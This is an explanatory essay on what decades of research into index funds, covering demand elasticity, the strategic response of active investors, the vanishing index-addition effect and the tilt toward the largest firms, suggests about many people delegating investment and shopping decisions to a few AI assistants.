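# What Index Fund Research Suggests About Mass Delegation to a Few AI Models

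## Index funds, AI assistants and the question that links them

An index fund is an investment fund that holds every stock on a public list in fixed proportions. The best-known list is the S&P 500, which covers about 500 large American companies. Nobody at the fund judges whether a stock is cheap or expensive. An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, uses a large language model to recommend things to a user or choose them on the user's behalf. A saver who puts money into an index fund and a shopper who tells an assistant to pick a washing machine have both handed a choice to a rule that millions of other people also use.

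The forum post *What happens when everyone asks the same consultant?* describes how a handful of language models now give advice that people once got from many different consultants. Investing went through a comparable change earlier. Over about thirty years, a large share of investors stopped choosing stocks and bought whole indexes instead, and economists have measured much of what followed. Whether their findings apply to AI assistants depends first on how an index fund trades.

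### What an index fund does when prices change

A typical index fund is capitalisation-weighted, meaning it holds each company in proportion to its total market value. Suppose a stock market has two companies, A worth $900 million and B worth $100 million. If savers put $10 million into an index fund, the fund buys $9 million of A and $1 million of B, and so ends up with 1% of each.

Now suppose A's price doubles. The fund's stake in A doubles in value too, so its proportions still match the market and the manager has nothing to trade. The fund does not sell A when it becomes expensive or buy more when it becomes cheap, though it now puts about 95 cents of each new dollar into A, up from 90. Active investors, by contrast, choose holdings by judgement and may sell when a price looks high or buy when it looks low.

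Economists measure this difference with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which buyers cut the quantity they want when the price rises 1%. Suppose the other shareholders of A and B have an elasticity of 0.5. The index fund wants 1% of the shares, and the companies are not issuing new ones, so the other shareholders have to sell 1% of theirs. They sell only 0.5% if the price rises 1%, so it has to rise 2% before the fund gets its shares. The price multiplier, the percentage by which a price moves when buyers want to hold 1% more, is therefore 2, which is one divided by the elasticity.

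An index fund has an elasticity of demand of roughly zero. If half the money in a market sits in index funds and the other half has an elasticity of 1, the average is 0.5. The real number looks somewhat lower. *The Rise of Passive Investing* (Huebner, 2024), a talk to the Swedish fund industry, put the elasticity for a typical US stock at about 0.4, which gives a multiplier of 2.5. Each further saver who switches to index funds lowers the average, unless the remaining active investors start to respond more strongly to prices. How much they do so is the central dispute about index funds and prices.

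### How much money follows the list

*Passive Investing and the Rise of Mega-Firms* (Jiang, Vayanos and Zheng, 2025) reports that index funds held $23 billion of US stocks in 1993, or 0.44% of the market, and $8.4 trillion, or 16%, in 2021. According to the *2026 Investment Company Fact Book* from the Investment Company Institute, the US fund industry's trade association, index funds that invest mainly in US stocks held 19% of the US market at the end of 2025, up from 11% ten years earlier. The share held by active funds fell from 18% to 11% over the same period.

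Some people also cite a much larger figure, 52%, but that is index funds' share of the money in all long-term funds, including bond funds. It is a poor measure of who owns the stock market.

The 19% figure, which ICI describes as small, excludes investors who copy an index without buying an index fund, and many large investors do this. A pension fund can hold the S&P 500 stocks itself, and a nominally active manager can stay so close to the index that the difference hardly matters.

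The economists Alex Chinco and Marco Sammon found a way to measure this money too. When an index adds or drops a company, everyone who tracks the index has to trade the company's shares at about the same time. On 25 June 2021, for example, the cooler maker YETI moved from the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies, to the Russell 1000, an index of larger ones, and trading in its shares spiked. Chinco and Sammon used the size of such spikes and the stock's weight in each index to estimate the total amount of money tracking the index, whoever owns it. Across five indices, they estimated that this money made up 33.3% of the US market in 2021, about double the figure for funds alone.

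Huebner reports a third approach, which compares each institution's portfolio with the market's proportions. On that measure, the active share of investors fell from 81% in 2001 to 59% in 2020, which would leave around two-fifths passive. The broader measures are the better guide here because the effect on prices depends on how much money is invested without regard to price, not on how the account is labelled.

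Over the same years, the largest companies grew much larger relative to the rest. The ten biggest stocks made up 17% of the S&P 500 in 2015 and almost 40% in September 2026, according to Carlson's *It's a Concentrated World* (2026). Each of the ten was worth at least a trillion dollars. The present figure alone cannot show that index funds caused this concentration, because the top ten had also reached 39% of the index in 1964, and the first index mutual funds appeared only in the 1970s. The 1964 figure comes from Morningstar's *Four charts that expose market concentration risk*, an article by an employee of Capital Group, which sells actively managed funds. Jiang and colleagues argue on other grounds that money entering index funds does raise the largest firms' prices the most.

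### How far people have handed choices to AI

The equivalent numbers for AI assistants are much less reliable, partly because "using AI" can mean asking an assistant for advice, following that advice, or letting the assistant carry out the decision. Only the last fully resembles buying an index fund.

Many investors ask AI about their investments, though surveys disagree widely about how many. International Adviser's *One in four UK retail investors uses AI to inform financial decisions* reports a survey by the fund manager Fidelity International, which found that 23% of British retail investors (people investing their own money) use generative AI to support their decisions. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors by the website Investing.com that put the share at 62%. SoFi's *AI investing survey 2026* (2026) puts it at 75%, and also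 found that many users check what the AI tells them. Some of the spread must come from differences in country and date. A good deal probably comes from wording, since "use AI for investment decisions" can cover anything from asking what a bond is to copying a portfolio.

Surveys that ask narrower questions find lower AI use. In the Investing.com survey, only 22% used AI to help with decisions about their portfolios. The trading platform eToro asked specifically about using AI tools to pick or alter investments. Its *Retail investors flock to AI tools* (2025) reports that the share rose from 13% in 2024 to 19% in August 2025, among 11,000 investors in 13 countries. eToro's *US Retail Investors Flock to AI Tools* (2025) gives 30% for the thousand Americans it surveyed, which is probably the source of later press reports that about 30% of investors in general manage their portfolios with AI.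 eToro, SoFi and Fidelity all sell investment services, so they have an interest in showing that customers are rushing towards new tools.

Even people who pick stocks with an AI assistant mostly make the final decision themselves. Slashdot's *Experts Urge Caution About Using ChatGPT To Pick Stocks* relays a description, originally from Reuters, of investors who type a question, read the analysis, then decide for themselves and place the trade through a broker.

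The same gap exists in shopping. Salesforce, which sells AI agents to retailers, attributed $262 billion of the $1.29 trillion spent online worldwide in the 2025 holiday season, about 20%, to the influence of AI. Influence here means that a model helped somebody decide. Purchases that an AI agent completed from start to finish were a small fraction of sales, according to State of AI's *Will AI Agents Do Your Shopping?*, and no major retailer had published its figure. It was only in September 2025 that OpenAI first let American users buy from sellers on the craft marketplace Etsy without leaving ChatGPT.

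The delegated share, written *q*, is the fraction of the money or purchases in a market that AI assistants allocate. None of these surveys measures it, because they count people rather than money. Suppose 30% of investors use an assistant to pick investments, and each lets it allocate a tenth of their portfolio. If everyone is equally rich, *q* is 3%. If the users are younger and poorer than average, *q* is lower still. The Fidelity survey suggests they are younger, where 36% of British investors under 35 used AI, against 5% of those over 55. The corresponding figure for index funds is somewhere between a fifth and two-fifths of the US stock market.

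Heavy delegation to AI assistants has therefore mostly not happened yet, at least in the sense that matters for prices. It could happen quickly, because many people already ask assistants for advice, and going from reading a recommendation to approving it with one tap is a small step.

### Two claims, and who has examined them

Two claims about mass delegation to a few assistants invite comparison with index funds. One is that it would concentrate markets, sending a larger share of investment or sales to the companies that are already biggest. The other is that it would increase volatility, the size of the swings in prices or, for shops, in sales.

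Index funds may direct money towards the largest firms and make the market less elastic, so that prices move further when somebody buys or sells. AI assistants may affect prices differently, because an index fund ignores the news, while an assistant reads it and may suggest acting on it. Index funds might enlarge price swings by removing investors who would have traded against them, while assistants might do so by prompting many people to make the same trade at the same time. An assistant that advised people to trade against mispricing would calm the market, which no index fund can do.

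What assistants recommend matters just as much, and the early evidence on this is mixed. ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots Chase Headlines When Picking Stocks, Research Finds* (2026) describes a study in which four leading chatbots favoured large technology stocks. *AI Financial Advice* (2026), a study of two newer models, found that following their advice would move most people towards diversified stock funds. Many such funds are index funds, so relying on AI assistants might lead more people to invest in index funds.

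Officials have also warned about volatility. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a European Central Bank forum in June 2026 that AI agents could cause a "market meltdown" by all responding to the same signal in the same way at the same time, according to The Next Web's *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026). The Bank had already told Parliament that it was simulating AI risks with a focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In 2025, economists at the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, warned that retail investing with AI could contribute to herding and liquidity crises.

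At a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta conference in May 2026, the investor and researcher Paul Kedrosky described a simulation he was running in which prices began to move in lockstep and crises followed one another once AI traders had only about 6% of the market (transcript of Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?*, 2026). Kedrosky called the work experimental, so the 6% is better read as a hint that a modest *q* might matter than as a threshold.

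The precedents cited in these warnings are market crashes, not index funds. Kohli compares AI wealth advice with portfolio insurance, the formulas that made big institutions sell into the falling market of October 1987, and with August 2007, when quantitative funds with similar holdings all sold at once. These are sensible precedents for a panic but less useful for slow effects, such as a drift of money towards the largest companies. Index funds provide three decades of gradual change to study, with holdings and flows recorded throughout.

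No economist or official body appears to have tested the comparison by asking which measured effects of index funds should reappear when people delegate to AI. The nearest work uses simulations. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, filled an artificial market with language-model traders and found that they steadied the price when their shared information was right and destabilised it when the information was wrong. Kohli's simulation suggests that crowding and market-wide selling may have different causes. Assistants with similar opinions crowded into the same individual stocks, but the market-wide selling came from automatic rules that cut a client's risk after a fall.

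## What happens to prices when fewer investors react to them

Suppose that 30% of the investors in a stock stop paying attention to its price. Simple averaging suggests that the market's elasticity falls by 30%, because those investors no longer contribute to it. A common view in finance is that elasticity does not fall at all, because when some investors stop buying cheap shares, others buy them instead.

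Haddad, Huebner and Loualiche (2025) estimate in *How Competitive Is the Stock Market?* that the remaining investors make up about two-thirds of the lost response to prices, and that twenty years of growth in passive investing made demand for individual stocks 11% more inelastic. (The elasticity of 0.4 mentioned earlier came from a talk by Huebner.) Other economists have since argued that the usual methods for measuring elasticity, including one used in this paper, give estimates that are far too low.

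### How investors respond to one another

An investor's demand for a stock depends partly on how closely other investors watch its price. If many of them buy whenever the price dips, the dips are small and there is little to gain by watching too. If most of them leave, the dips get deeper and watching becomes more profitable. Shopping for apples is different, because a shopper's demand depends on taste and budget, not on how carefully other shoppers compare prices.

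Haddad and colleagues put this into one equation:

*Eᵢ = Bᵢ − χE*

Here *Eᵢ* is one investor's elasticity, and *E* is the elasticity of the whole market, the average over all investors weighted by the shares they hold. *Bᵢ* is the investor's personal baseline, which reflects traits such as appetite for risk and confidence in their own forecasts. The strategic response, χ (chi), is how strongly the investor reacts to everybody else. If χ is 3 and the market's elasticity drops by 0.1, the investor's elasticity rises by 0.3.

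If χ is zero, investors behave like the apple shoppers and don't react more to prices when others stop reacting. If χ is very large, even a small drop in the market's elasticity makes investors react much more to prices, so the elasticity hardly changes overall.

Each investor's elasticity depends on the average, and the average depends on each investor, so the two have to agree. Haddad and colleagues begin with a market of identical investors who all have elasticity *E₀*. The equation then says that *E₀ = B − χE₀*, so the baseline *B* must be *(1 + χ)E₀*. Now a fraction α of the investors stay active, and the rest become passive, with an elasticity of zero. The market's new elasticity is α times that of an active investor:

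*E = α[(1 + χ)E₀ − χE]*

Collecting the terms in *E* gives

*E = E₀ · α(1 + χ) / (1 + αχ)*

With α = 0.7 and χ = 3, which are close to the values for the US market, the numerator is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 and the denominator is 1 + 2.1 = 3.1, so the new elasticity is about 0.90 of the old one. This is a fall of about 10%. Elasticity would fall by 30% if nobody responded, and would not fall at all if the other investors filled the whole gap. The table shows the same calculation for other values of χ, and its last column starts from a price multiplier of 2.5.

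| Strategic response χ | Market elasticity (was 1) | Each active investor's elasticity (was 1) | Price multiplier (was 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 4.6 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 1.18 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.29 | 2.8 |
| 18 | 0.98 | 1.40 | 2.6 |
| Infinite | 1.00 | 1.43 | 2.5 |

With a χ of 3, each active investor adds three points of elasticity for every point the market loses. This does not fully make up for the loss, because all active investors respond at once. As they become more price-sensitive, the market's elasticity partly recovers, which leaves each of them less reason to react further. Their elasticity ends up 29% higher than before, short of the 43% increase needed to replace the elasticity lost to passive investing.

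Haddad and colleagues also derive the result if each investor overlooks this and assumes nobody else will respond. With the same numbers, their formula for that case gives a market a third more elastic than at the start. How completely the gap closes therefore depends partly on how well investors anticipate one another and partly on what it costs them to react.

Investors face several obstacles to trading more aggressively in a company. They have to research it first. A fund manager may have a mandate that forbids large bets, or clients who leave after a bad quarter. Investors also cannot observe the market's elasticity directly, so they have to guess it from evidence such as how far prices jump when somebody trades.

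The first row of the table, where χ is negative, covers the case where investors copy each other's withdrawal. Large investors might do this because trading gets more expensive when few others are willing to take the opposite side, and people who follow their friends might do it too. A 30% loss of active investors then reduces the market's elasticity by almost half. Theory alone cannot determine even the sign of χ, so Haddad and colleagues turned to data.

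### Estimating the response from portfolios

US law requires every institution that manages more than $100 million to report its stock holdings each quarter on a form called 13F. Haddad and colleagues used the filings from 2001 to 2020, which cover about 80% of the value of the US stock market. They compared how much each institution held of different stocks, given the stocks' prices and four features of the companies: size (measured by accounting value), profitability, investment and dividends.

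χ measures how strongly investors react to one another's price sensitivity. One reason it is hard to estimate is that when a stock's owners all react strongly to its price, they may be reacting to one another, or the stock may have attracted price-sensitive investors. Haddad and colleagues separate these explanations by comparing how one institution trades different stocks, each with a different set of other owners. Suppose a fund holds both Tesla and GameStop, and the other owners of GameStop are much more price-sensitive than the other owners of Tesla. If the fund trades less aggressively in GameStop, the difference is evidence about χ, because the fund is the same in both cases. The method would not work if every stock had the same mix of owners, or if institutions fell into separate groups that never held the same stocks.

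The other difficulty is that investors push up the prices of stocks they like. A naive comparison would show institutions holding a lot of expensive stocks and wrongly suggest that high prices attract them. The estimate therefore requires what economists call an instrument, which is a reason for a high price that is unrelated to how much investors like the company.

The instrument relies on restrictions on what institutions may buy. Many funds can only hold certain kinds of stock, and a stock that is open to more money tends to have a higher price, whatever its prospects. Haddad and colleagues calculated how much money would reach each stock if every other institution spread its assets equally over all the stocks open to it. They counted a stock as open to an institution if the institution had held it at some point in the previous three years. The economists Ralph Koijen and Motohiro Yogo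 introduced this instrument in 2019, and much of the recent work on elasticity uses it. Haddad and colleagues built a second one the same way for the elasticity of the other owners.

The estimate of χ is 2.97, with a standard error of 0.47. Across thirteen variations, such as using older figures for the size of each fund or giving more weight to large investors, χ stayed between 2.30 and 3.27. Without the instrument for the other owners' elasticity, χ fell to 0.04, so the conclusion that investors respond to one another at all depends on that instrument being sound.

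The estimate also helps in judging the "somebody else will do it" view. If half of all investors became passive, χ would have to be at least 18 for the other half to make up 90% of the loss.

Haddad and colleagues used χ to calculate the effect of passive investing through the pass-through, the fraction of a percentage fall in the active share that becomes a percentage fall in elasticity. The formula is 1 / (1 + χ × active share). With χ at 3 and an active share that averaged 68% over the period, the pass-through is 1 / (1 + 3 × 0.68), or about a third.

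The active share fell from 81% to 59%. That is a 27% drop, but the calculation uses logarithms, which make it 32%, and a third of that is the published 11%. Buying $1 of a typical stock used to raise the company's market value by about $2.50, and now raises it by about $2.80.

Counting only money in index mutual funds and exchange-traded funds (index funds whose shares trade on an exchange), passive investing's share of the market grew by 15 percentage points over thirty years, and the same pass-through gives a fall in elasticity of about 6%. The 6% and 11% estimates differ because they count different investors as passive, and the broader measure seems better for the reason given earlier.

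Haddad and colleagues also checked the result against index changes. When a company moves between the Russell 1000 and the Russell 2000, its passive ownership changes mechanically. They found a pass-through of 0.35 around these moves, close to a third. This support is weaker than it looks because the elasticities on one side of the comparison come from the same model.

Average elasticity across stocks fell by about a third over the period, from 0.41 to 0.27, which is much more than 11%. It rose until about the 2008 financial crisis and then dropped. A large part of the decline came from active investors, who became less sensitive to prices after the crisis. This fits with other evidence that actively managed funds have been moving closer to their indices. If active investors had not responded to each other, elasticity would have fallen about twice as much as it did.

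The model assumes that the investors who become passive are a representative sample of the active ones. If savers mostly left funds that barely reacted to prices, the market's responsiveness to prices fell by less than 11%. The model also leaves out new investors who might arrive to take advantage of mispricing. It covers only how investors choose between stocks, and the evidence on how much money they put into stocks as a whole is quite different.

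### How far a purchase moves a price

An 11% fall in elasticity matters a lot if the multiplier is 2.5, but very little if it is 0.001. The smaller figure is consistent with standard textbook models of investors who care only about risk and return, which imply elasticities for single stocks in the thousands. In those models a company's shares have hundreds of close substitutes, so a tiny rise in price is enough to make investors sell.

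Almost no empirical study finds anything like that. Chaudhry (2026), in *How (Not) to Identify Demand Elasticities in Dynamic Asset Markets*, a set of discussion slides on the paper of the same name, summarises work since the 1980s as giving a multiplier of about 2 for single stocks. Other estimates are somewhat lower. Wang (2025), in *Estimating Investor Demand Elasticity with Endogenous Firm Responses*, points out that companies issue new shares when their price is high and that this improves their business, which justifies some of the price rise after a purchase. Accounting for this raised the estimated elasticity from 1.2 to 1.7, which is a multiplier of about 0.6.

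*Rethinking Volume* (Van der Beck, Bretscher and Fu, 2025) uses a different method that avoids instruments. It starts from the fact that investors trade surprisingly little once round trips are left out. More than half of a typical company's shares may change hands in a quarter, but most of this is people buying shares and selling them again. Less than 10% of the shares pass lastingly from some investors to others, while prices move a good deal.

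There are two ways this could happen. Investors may all change their minds together, so that the price moves without much trading. Or they may disagree, and trade little because it takes a big price change to get anybody to take the other side. So van der Beck and colleagues derived a lower limit on the multiplier:

*M ≥ (price volatility / net trading volume) × √(1/ρ − 1)*

Here ρ is the share of changes in demand that investors have in common, from 0 to 1. For the average stock, the ratio of volatility to net volume is about 1, so a multiplier below 0.1 would require ρ to be above 0.99. Investors plainly don't agree that closely. Van der Beck and colleagues used stock analysts' forecasts to estimate agreement and got values for ρ of 0.58 and 0.27, which put lower limits on the multiplier of 0.75 and 1.0. The argument assumes that demand is roughly linear in price, and analysts are a rough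 stand-in for investors, but only a very large error would bring the multiplier down to textbook levels.

Money entering the stock market as a whole seems to move prices even more. *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2023) estimates that when investors sell $1 of bonds and buy $1 of stocks, the total value of the stock market rises by about $5. Gabaix and Koijen call this the inelastic markets hypothesis, and say that most standard models predict an effect about 100 times smaller.

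In their simplest explanation, one fund owns the entire stock market, worth $80, along with $20 of bonds, and its rules require it to keep 80% of its money in stocks. A saver moves $1 out of a bond fund and into this one. The fund tries to put 80 cents of it into stocks, but there are no other stocks to buy, so the price goes up. The stocks it already owns are now worth more, so the fund has more money and must try to buy still more stocks, which raises the price again. This stops when the stocks are worth $84 and the bonds $21, which is 80% and 20% of $105. An attempt to buy 80 cents of stocks has raised their value by $4, or five times as much.

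Real markets have more flexible investors than this, but perhaps not many more. Gabaix and Koijen point out that many institutions keep a stable share of their money in stocks. Hedge funds could trade against a mispriced market, but they hold less than 5% of it and tend to cut their stock holdings in bad times. Only about 0.6% of the market moves between a typical pair of investor groups, such as households and pension funds, in a quarter.

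To make their estimate, Gabaix and Koijen searched quarterly US data from 1993 to 2018 for times when one large group of investors bought or sold for reasons of its own. They then measured the effect on the price of the whole market. Haddad and colleagues used a quite different method.

The $5 figure applies to money that moves from bonds to stocks. A saver who switches from an active stock fund to an index fund has the same amount in stocks before and after, so the multiplier for single stocks is the relevant one. The $5 figure would matter if index funds, by being cheap and simple, persuaded people to hold more stocks in total. The effect on prices also varies with company size, because demand for large companies' shares seems to be the least elastic.

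### The index effect and its disappearance

Additions to the S&P 500 seem to offer the cleanest test of whether other investors' demand is inelastic. If it is, a company's share price should jump when it joins the index, because the funds that track the index have to buy its shares.

Economists have studied these additions since the 1980s and found such jumps, but they have disagreed about how long the jumps last. One of the first studies, by Lawrence Harris and Eitan Gurel in 1986, found that the price rise faded within two weeks. Robin Greenwood and Marco Sammon reported in 2025 that the effect has disappeared for the S&P 500, as van Binsbergen, David and Opp note in *How (Not) to Identify Demand Elasticities in Dynamic Asset Markets* (2026). Studies of some other indices find effects that last longer.

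The shrinking price jump when companies join an index is hard to reconcile with a multiplier of 2. If the funds tracking an index own 10% of each member, they have to buy 10% of a new member's shares, which should raise its price by 20%. Index funds buy less on balance when the company moves up from an index of smaller firms, because the funds tracking the old index sell at the same time. Even so, the jump should have grown as more money followed the index.

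One possible explanation is that enough investors are now ready to sell to index funds at a small premium, which would mean that demand is more elastic than the estimates suggest, at least for a trade that everybody understands. Another is that traders guess which companies will be added and buy them early. The price then rises before the announcement, and we can learn very little about elasticity from the small change on the day. Because it is hard to tell these explanations apart from that day's price alone, the disappearance is some evidence against a high multiplier, but the possibility of early buying makes it weaker than it first appears.

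### Why a lasting price change misleads the usual method

Van Binsbergen and colleagues have a more general objection. An elasticity is supposed to describe how buyers respond when the price of something changes and the thing itself stays the same, as a loaf of bread does. But part of what investors pay for in a share is the price they will get when they sell it. If today's price and next year's price both rise by 1%, the share costs more and is also worth more.

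They give the example of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, unexpectedly promising that for a year it will keep the price of an asset that pays no dividends 1% higher than it would otherwise be, and then let it fall back over a week. The price rises by 1% at once. An investor deciding how much of the asset to hold considers its future returns, which for the next year are the same as they would have been without the promise. So the investor keeps the same share of their wealth in it. An economist who compares portfolios before and after the announcement sees a 1% price rise and no reaction, and records an elasticity of zero.

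A year later the same investors know that the price is about to drop by 1% in a week. Because that is a terrible return for one week, they rush to sell, and the Federal Reserve has to buy a great deal to keep its promise. These investors were very sensitive to price all along, but the economist observed them when they had no reason to show it.

The size of the error in measured elasticity depends on how long the price change lasts. Suppose investors can trade once a day, and an unusual price has a fixed chance each day of returning to normal, so that it lasts two years on average. Investors then expect only about 1/730 of the correction tomorrow, so they react about 1/730 as strongly as they would if they expected all of it. The measured elasticity is therefore about 1/730 of what van Binsbergen and colleagues count as the true one. If investors instead expect the price to keep climbing before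 it falls, they buy more of the asset after it becomes expensive, and the measured elasticity has the wrong sign.

To get the right answer, they say, an economist needs a price change that nobody expected, affects only one asset, and vanishes by the next time investors can trade. Few price changes in financial markets meet these conditions. For example, the rules about which stocks an institution may buy change slowly, so a stock that is expensive because many funds are allowed to hold it will probably still be expensive next month.

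They tested this with the instrument that Koijen and Yogo introduced and Haddad and colleagues also used. If a price that is 1% too high for this reason went back to normal within a month, the stock should return 1% less than others over that month. Instead, across several versions of the test, these stocks returned slightly more than others, by 0.03% to 0.09% for each 1% that the price was too high.

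They then re-estimated the demand of large institutions from 1980 to 2017 without Koijen and Yogo's restriction that demand must fall when the price rises. Between 46% and 58% of the elasticities came out negative. It seems more likely that the method is failing to pick up what it is meant to than that, about half the time, institutions want a stock more because it is expensive.

Their own model implies that investors who could trade at every instant would have an infinite elasticity, so any finite value is a sign that something stops investors from trading freely. On this view, the 0.4 figure describes how investors react to one kind of slow price change, and is weak evidence of how alert they are.

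He, Kondor and Li (2025), in *Demand Elasticity in Dynamic Asset Pricing*, found a different problem that leads in the same direction. Standard methods treat an unexpected change in a stock's supply as changing its expected return but not its risk. But investors who absorb the extra shares will trade them again later, which changes the stock's volatility and how it moves with their other holdings. Their demand therefore shifts while economists are trying to measure it. In their calibrated model, the measured slope of demand is about 40% of the true slope.

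Van Binsbergen and colleagues describe the real demand curves as "substantially steeper" than the estimates, by which they mean that investors react more. Their slope is the change in the quantity investors want when the expected return changes, so a larger slope means a stronger reaction. On the usual diagram, with price on the vertical axis, a steep demand curve instead means that buyers hardly react. If the measured slope is 40% of the real one, investors respond about two and a half times as strongly as the standard methods suggest.

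That correction is large, but far smaller than a factor of 730. Applied directly to a single-stock elasticity of 0.4, it would give 1, which is within the range of existing estimates. The two papers measure different things, so this is only a rough guide to size. He and colleagues also found that the bias they identified remains even when the supply change is tiny or purely temporary, so finding a short-lived price change would not be enough to remove it.

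Some economists doubt that there is a single true elasticity. Fuchs, Fukuda and Neuhann (2026) argue that elasticities for assets cannot be estimated from data without first assuming a model of what investors want, so the estimates reflect the assumptions. Haddad, He and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. *Causal Inference for Asset Pricing* shows that if investors substitute evenly among similar stocks, standard regressions recover how much an investor shifts between two similar stocks when one becomes relatively more expensive, but not how investors would react if a whole group of stocks, or the entire market, became more expensive.

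### The reply: it depends what you want to know

Chaudhry's slides are the most direct answer to van Binsbergen and colleagues. In his example, a shop cuts the price of cereal by 10%. Customers stock up if the cut lasts one day, but buy only a little more each week if it is permanent. Neither reaction is the true elasticity. A shop that needs to clear its shelves before a delivery should look at the one-day reaction, and a shop that wants to pass on higher costs should look at the permanent one.

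Chaudhry says economists who study flows of money into stocks mostly want to measure the response to permanent changes, because government purchases, new debt and shifts in investors' preferences tend to last. On this reading, the standard methods estimate a useful quantity, and van Binsbergen and colleagues compare it with a different one.

He uses a formula from Gabaix and Koijen to connect the two:

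*M = 1 / (ζ + κφ)*

*M* is the price multiplier, ζ is the elasticity for a permanent price change, κ is the elasticity for a very brief one and φ is the speed at which the purchase reverses. With made-up values of 0.4 for ζ and 20 for κ, investors react fifty times as strongly to brief changes as to permanent ones. If somebody buys 1% of a company and never sells, φ is zero and the price rises by 2.5%. If the same investors all expect the buyer to sell again in about a month, φ is 12 per year and the price rises by about 0.004%.

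Chaudhry agrees with much of the criticism. He says measured elasticities do depend on the kind of price change, and economists should be careful about applying a number from index additions to central bank purchases. But he disputes that investors' weak reaction to prices is an illusion. From their estimate for the whole market, Gabaix and Koijen calculated an elasticity of about 1 for brief price changes, compared with 22 in a model without frictions. So by their estimate, investors react weakly even on the measure that van Binsbergen and colleagues prefer. The calculation relies on assumptions about dividends and how quickly flows reverse, and it covers the whole market, so it doesn't settle the question for individual stocks.

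Van Binsbergen and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from a similar calculation. They consider investors who own 60% of the stock market, have ordinary attitudes to risk, face no obstacles to trading, and initially keep 75% of their wealth in stocks. Suppose the price of the market rises permanently by 1%. The only effect on their returns is that the dividend yield, initially 1.7% a year, falls slightly, which lowers their expected return by less than 0.02 percentage points a year. This gives them little reason to sell, so they cut their stock holdings only to about 74.8% of their wealth.

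A purchase of just 0.32% of all shares produces the 1% rise, a multiplier of about 3. These investors are perfectly alert, yet they produce a multiplier that many economists would take as proof of sluggishness. The two sides disagree about why permanent purchases move prices so much, but they agree that it can happen.

### What survives if investors are much more elastic than they seem

Index funds hold on to what they buy, so much of their effect on prices depends on the multiplier for a lasting change in demand. That multiplier can be large in van Binsbergen and colleagues' own model. They calculate that raising a price for about a year takes only about 2% of the immediate purchases needed to raise it by the same amount for a week. A steady flow of money into index funds could therefore move prices a good deal, even if a pension fund's one-off trade would barely move them.

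Prices today depend on what investors expect others to hold in the future. If people expect index funds to keep growing, some of the effect of next year's inflows is already in this year's prices. Comparing a month's inflows with that month's price change could therefore greatly overstate or understate their effect. In the extreme case, a central bank announces purchases and the price moves before it buys anything, so the multiplier that day (the price change relative to the amount bought) is infinite.

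The 11% fall in elasticity depends only on α and χ, because the starting elasticity *E₀* cancels out of the percentage change in the formula. If every elasticity in the market were 100 times higher, the rise of passive investing would still have cut elasticity by about a tenth, but the multiplier would have gone only from 0.025 to 0.028, a change too small to matter.

This also assumes that χ is right, and χ comes from the disputed instruments. If the method understated every elasticity by the same factor, χ would not change, because the factor appears on both sides of the equation for *Eᵢ* and cancels. But van Binsbergen and colleagues got negative elasticities about half the time, and a constant factor cannot turn a positive elasticity into a negative one. The difference between 11% and, say, 5% or 20% therefore doesn't mean much.

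The claim that some of the lost elasticity is never replaced looks safer, because χ is finite as long as trading against a wrong price takes effort or risk. If χ is finite, having fewer investors who react to prices makes the market less elastic. There is also separate evidence of such effects on how much prices move and how much they reveal about companies, and it doesn't depend on measuring elasticity correctly.

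One finding suggests that the change has not been large. Van der Beck and colleagues calculated their lower limit on the multiplier for each period and found that the long-term effect of purchases on prices has stayed about the same for thirty years, even as trading rose fivefold and the share of money in index funds grew enormously. If passive investing had greatly weakened the market's resistance to purchases, we would expect this measure to show some sign of it. The measure is probably too rough to detect a rise from $2.50 to $2.80 over two decades, so the finding is compatible with Haddad and colleagues' estimate. It fits much less well with the idea that index funds have already made prices highly sensitive to whoever happens to be buying.

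## Why money in index funds favours the largest companies

An index fund buys the same percentage of every company, as in the two-company market of A and B. ThinkAdvisor's *Are Passive Funds Getting Dangerous* (2026) points out that $1 of every $3 put into the S&P 500 buys shares in just seven companies, but those seven also make up about a third of the index's value. The larger sums going to the largest companies therefore don't explain their rise on their own, although this is a popular explanation. If buying 1% of each company raised every share price by the same percentage, index funds would favour none of them.

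Research Affiliates, an investment firm that promotes alternatives to capitalisation-weighting, argues in *Passive Aggressive* (2025) that new index-fund money puts too much into overvalued stocks. That objection applies however many dollars an overvalued company gets, but it does not explain why buying the same percentage of each company's shares should move a large company's price further than a small one's. Jiang and colleagues, in the *Review of Financial Studies*, offer an explanation that depends on how much risk active investors will bear.

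### A switch that changes no price

The model has three kinds of investor. Active investors can buy whatever they like and can also sell short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. Index investors hold only an index. Noise traders hold a fixed number of each company's shares whatever the price, perhaps because they like the brand.

Suppose for now that there are no noise traders and the index covers every company. If index investors own 10% of each company, active investors must own the other 90%, since somebody has to own all the shares. Individual active funds will differ, but their combined holdings have the same proportions as the index.

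Now some savers in the market with A and B move $50 million from a representative mix of active funds to an index fund. The active funds sell $45 million of A and $5 million of B, and the index fund needs to buy the same amounts. Neither price has to move, however many people switch. The market does become less elastic, but that matters only when somebody wants to buy more than others want to sell. Noise traders don't change this result if they own the same fraction of every company.

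So in this neutral case, the shift from active to index funds does not by itself affect the largest companies. This holds only if the index fund buys exactly what the active funds are selling. A rule that favours particular companies, as an AI assistant's advice might, would not be neutral.

### Why the largest firms react most

Most index money tracks only part of the market. The S&P 500 made up 81.5% of the value of listed US companies in April 2024. When savers move $100 from active funds to an S&P 500 fund, the active funds sell about $81.50 of S&P 500 shares and $18.50 of shares in smaller companies. The index fund buys $100 of S&P 500 shares, which adds $18.50 of demand for the larger companies.

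Noise traders can also make neutrality fail. Suppose they own 30% of a fashionable carmaker and none of an equally large food company. Active investors then own relatively little of the carmaker. When savers move from active funds to an index fund, the active funds have few carmaker shares to sell, but the index fund has to buy them in proportion to the carmaker's index weight. This creates a shortage of the carmaker's shares and a surplus of the food company's.

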